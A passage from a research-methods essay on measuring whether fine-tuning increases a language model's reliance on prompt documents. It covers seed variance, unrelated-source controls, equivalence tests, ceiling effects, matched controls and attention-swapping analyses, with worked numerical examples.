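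Many groups cannot reach those numbers, and three runs is common. Three runs also give a poor estimate of $\sigma$. According to *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.52 to 6.3 times the measured one. The noise also depends on what is measured. In the Greek experiment, the median length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words while accuracy fluctuated. Reliance may be steadier than accuracy, but a team would need to measure this.

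Repeating a training run with different seeds doesn't capture every source of random variation. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), the five seeds per condition set the starting values of the trained parameters and the order of the data, but all five runs share one generated dataset. A study needs runs on different collections of relevant documents to support a claim about such documents in general.

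### Comparing with an unrelated source

Training often makes a model more confident, and a more confident model can react more strongly to everything in its prompt. Even irrelevant text has some effect. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that short, irrelevant remarks before a question raised models' average confidence. In *The Quine Test* (2026), giving models a description of themselves changed their answers, but so did unrelated prose of the same length. Agreement with their usual answers was 0.917 to 0.935 with the description and 0.942 to 0.954 with the prose, so the description's own effect was much smaller than it would have seemed without the comparison.

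The imaginary team can therefore measure reliance on something unrelated to the training, such as a line in the prompt with a friend's guess at the answer. The table shows two possible results.

| | Reliance on documents | Reliance on the guess, result A | Reliance on the guess, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Trained with relevant documents | 1.8 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
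| Trained with irrelevant documents | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In result A, the document always matters 2.5 times as much as the guess, as it would if training had multiplied the model's logits, which has the same effect as sampling at a lower temperature. Reliance on documents did rise by the definition used here, but training with relevant documents made the model more decisive in general and had no effect specific to documents. In result B, the ratio is 3.0 with relevant documents and 2.5 with irrelevant ones, so relevant documents did have a specific effect.

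Ratios are a better comparison than differences here because extra confidence multiplies effects in log-odds. In result A, reliance on documents rose by 0.8 and reliance on the guess by 0.32. Subtracting would suggest a gain of 0.48 specific to documents, when there was none. The scale problem described by Roth and Sant'Anna applies here too, because the two sources start at different levels and were not randomly assigned.

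The guess must have some effect before training, or the ratio cannot be interpreted. Three or four unrelated sources would be better than one, since training can change reliance on hints too, as Gupta and colleagues found with reinforcement learning. Another check is to raise the trained model's temperature until its confidence on questions without documents matches the starting model's, then measure reliance again.

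### Testing on unfamiliar data

A model can do well on data like its training data for the wrong reason. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models to report some of their own internal values, such as the activation of one neuron. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers replaced the internal value with a different one, reports on many of the later layers were no better than chance. The models had learned to predict the value from the text instead of reading the value itself.

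If most training documents state the answer in the first sentence, the model may learn to copy from the first sentence. Replacing the fact there will then show high reliance, but replacing it in a document that puts the fact in its last paragraph would show less. The study should therefore also test subjects, lengths, layouts and writing styles that the training data did not include. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested their models on new questions, but a single language model had written both the training and the test documents, so their results may not apply to retrieved web pages.

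Testing on unfamiliar data can also reveal a difference that tests on familiar data would miss. Tang and colleagues trained a second group of models on replaced values. These models reported ordinary values more accurately than the first group did, and their advantage was larger on Bengali text than on English Wikipedia, which was closer to the training data.

If reliance rises only or mainly on data like the training data, the rise is still real, but the claim has to be narrower. In the DPO experiment on conflicting evidence, the trained model followed the prompt far more often on questions like its training data, but only somewhat more often on others.

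### Showing that something did not change

Parts of this design depend on showing that a quantity, such as reliance on the friend's guess, stayed the same. A non-significant result isn't enough, because a small or noisy study can produce one even when the quantity changed. To claim "no change", the team needs an equivalence test like the one in the GRPO experiments, with the range of negligible changes chosen in advance. The 90% interval for the change has to lie within that range. With a range of ±0.1, an interval of −0.05 to 0.09 would support the claim and one of −0.20 to 0.24 would not, though neither change is statistically significant.

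In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on bad medical advice and found that it recommended urgent care less often, with a 95% interval for the fall of 8.6 to 29.0 points. As a control, they fine-tuned the same model on good advice with identical settings. The control's change was not significant, but its interval ran from −4.3 to 18.3 points, and they had set 10 points as the smallest change that counts. The control may well have changed too, in the other direction. Comparing the two fine-tuned models directly is therefore better evidence than finding a significant change in one and not the other. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, because they came from resampling the 93 prompts.

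*Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) handles a similar control better. Language models played the members of a population, and the researchers checked that a placebo message did not change the population's trust in an institution. They had set a limit of 0.5 points on the response scale and judged the result by that limit instead of a p-value. At one setting, the placebo and control groups differed by 0.025 points. The limit has to suit the question, though, and 0.5 would be useless to the imaginary team, whose whole effect is 0.3.

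When many scores reach the limit of the scale, an equivalence test can support equivalence between groups that differ. This happened in the simulations reported in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, where the measured difference shrank towards zero and the interval around it narrowed as more scores reached the limit. If two checkpoints both follow the document on 99% of questions, the questions are too easy to show whether the checkpoints differ in reliance. The team should use documents that persuade the model only some of the time, and confirm that the test can detect a change in a model whose reliance is known to have risen.

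### A matched control in practice

*Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) has one of the most closely matched controls in this area. Zhou fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short problems in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML, or with the answer spelled backwards. In one arm, an ordinary instruction named the format, while in the other a meaningless code such as "::DAX::" stood for it. The problems, target responses and number of updates were identical, and each arm had three seeds. The overall size of the parameter changes was similar, at 9.19 to 9.71 across the Qwen runs. A difference between the arms therefore can't be due to different target responses or to much larger parameter changes in one arm.

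Zhou cut each network in two at a fixed layer and combined the early layers of the starting model ($B$) or the trained model ($D$) with the late layers of either one. Let $\Delta_B$ be the number of logits that the trained late layers add to the target token's lead when they follow the starting model's early layers, and $\Delta_D$ the number they add when they follow the trained model's. The measure is

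$$C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$$

A positive $C$ means that the change in the late layers works better when combined with the change in the early layers. In Qwen, $C$ was higher for the codes than for the instructions in all three pairs of runs, by 3.053, 9.504 and 4.134 logits, an average of 5.564.

Zhou gives a 95% interval of 3.070 to 9.467, from resampling both the seeds and the problems. That is nearly the range from the lowest seed to the highest, because resampling three values can hardly produce anything outside them. A conventional t-interval over the three runs is −3.0 to 14.1, which includes zero. The three Llama runs make the case much stronger, because their differences were all positive too and a t-interval over all six runs is 2.0 to 7.8.

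Each score compares the target token with an alternative. Zhou had planned to choose the alternative separately for each arm, but the two arms then had the same alternative in only 2 of 468 cases. After the first results, and before pooling them, Zhou switched to a shared alternative. The change was sensible and Zhou reports it openly, but the size of the effect depends a good deal on this choice. Without any alternative, the average difference in Qwen is only 2.152 logits, with an interval that barely excludes zero.

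None of this measures reliance on the code or the instruction, because $C$ compares different layers on the same prompt. Another of Zhou's results comes closer to measuring it. The test set had each problem in all four formats, and the trained models in both arms used the right format at least 99.8% of the time. In the arm with codes, nothing else in the prompt revealed the format, so those models must have relied on the code. The models in the other arm used the right format just as reliably, yet $C$ differed between the arms by several logits, so a difference in how the layers share the work evidently doesn't imply a difference in how much the output depends on the source.

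The study also can't show in which arm reliance grew more. It probably grew more with the codes, because they meant nothing to the starting models, which may already have followed ordinary instructions to some extent. To measure the growth, Zhou could put a different code or instruction in front of the same problem and compare the log-odds of each format before and after training.

### Testing whether attention carried the change

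If the 0.3 remains after these checks, the team can test whether attention produced it. They swap attention weights between the models in both directions, using random layers as a control, and calculate the transferred share $M$.

It matters which models exchange attention weights. Suppose reliance is 1.0 in the starting model and 1.8 in a model trained with relevant documents. Giving the starting model the trained model's attention weights raises its reliance to 1.4, so $M$ is 0.5. This doesn't show that attention explains half of the documents' effect, because reliance also rose by 0.5 in the control arm, and the 0.4 could all be part of that rise. The team should also swap attention weights between the two trained arms. If a control model gets the other arm's attention weights and its reliance rises from 1.5 to 1.65, attention accounts for half of the 0.3 difference between the arms in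 that direction.

The team should also report attention for the starting model and the control arm. Duggal and colleagues also tested a mechanism meant to steer attention towards relevant concepts. With the mechanism on, the model gave relevant concepts 2.758 times as much attention as distracting ones, and the preference appeared in all 197 questions where they could measure it. With the mechanism off, the ratio was 2.759, so the model already had that preference without it.

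### The least evidence each claim needs

Many people who want to check such claims can't see a model's weights or activations. They can still do most of the checking if they can send inputs to each model and observe its outputs, as the last column assumes.

| Claim | Least evidence | Possible with output access only? |
|---|---|---|
| This model relies on the source | Its answers change when the content of the source changes | Yes |
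| This checkpoint relies on the source more than the starting one | The same replacements in both checkpoints, on the same questions | Yes, if both checkpoints are available |
| This kind of training raises reliance | Several training runs, each compared with the starting checkpoint | Only with access to several trained copies |
| A particular ingredient raised reliance | Several runs with the ingredient and several matched runs without it | Only with access to both arms |
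| Reliance rose for this source in particular | A larger proportional rise than for several unrelated sources | Yes, if both checkpoints are available |
| Reliance did not change | An equivalence test with a range set in advance and no ceiling | Yes, if both checkpoints are available |
| Attention to the source rose | Attention weights from both checkpoints on identical tokens | No |
| The attention shift raised reliance | Attention weights swapped between models in both directions, with control layers | No |

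Ciaperoni and colleagues similarly hold that a control fine-tune requires an extra model but no access to its internals, while activation patching requires that access. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, so those customers could train both arms of the study.

Outside researchers may have to estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times. With 100 samples, the estimate of a true probability of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.04, which is good enough for many purposes. The method becomes unreliable when the probability is close to 1. If the true probability is 0.99, all 100 samples will give the same answer about 37% of the time, and the estimated log-odds will be infinite. Using harder questions, which keep the probability further from 1, helps more than taking extra samples.
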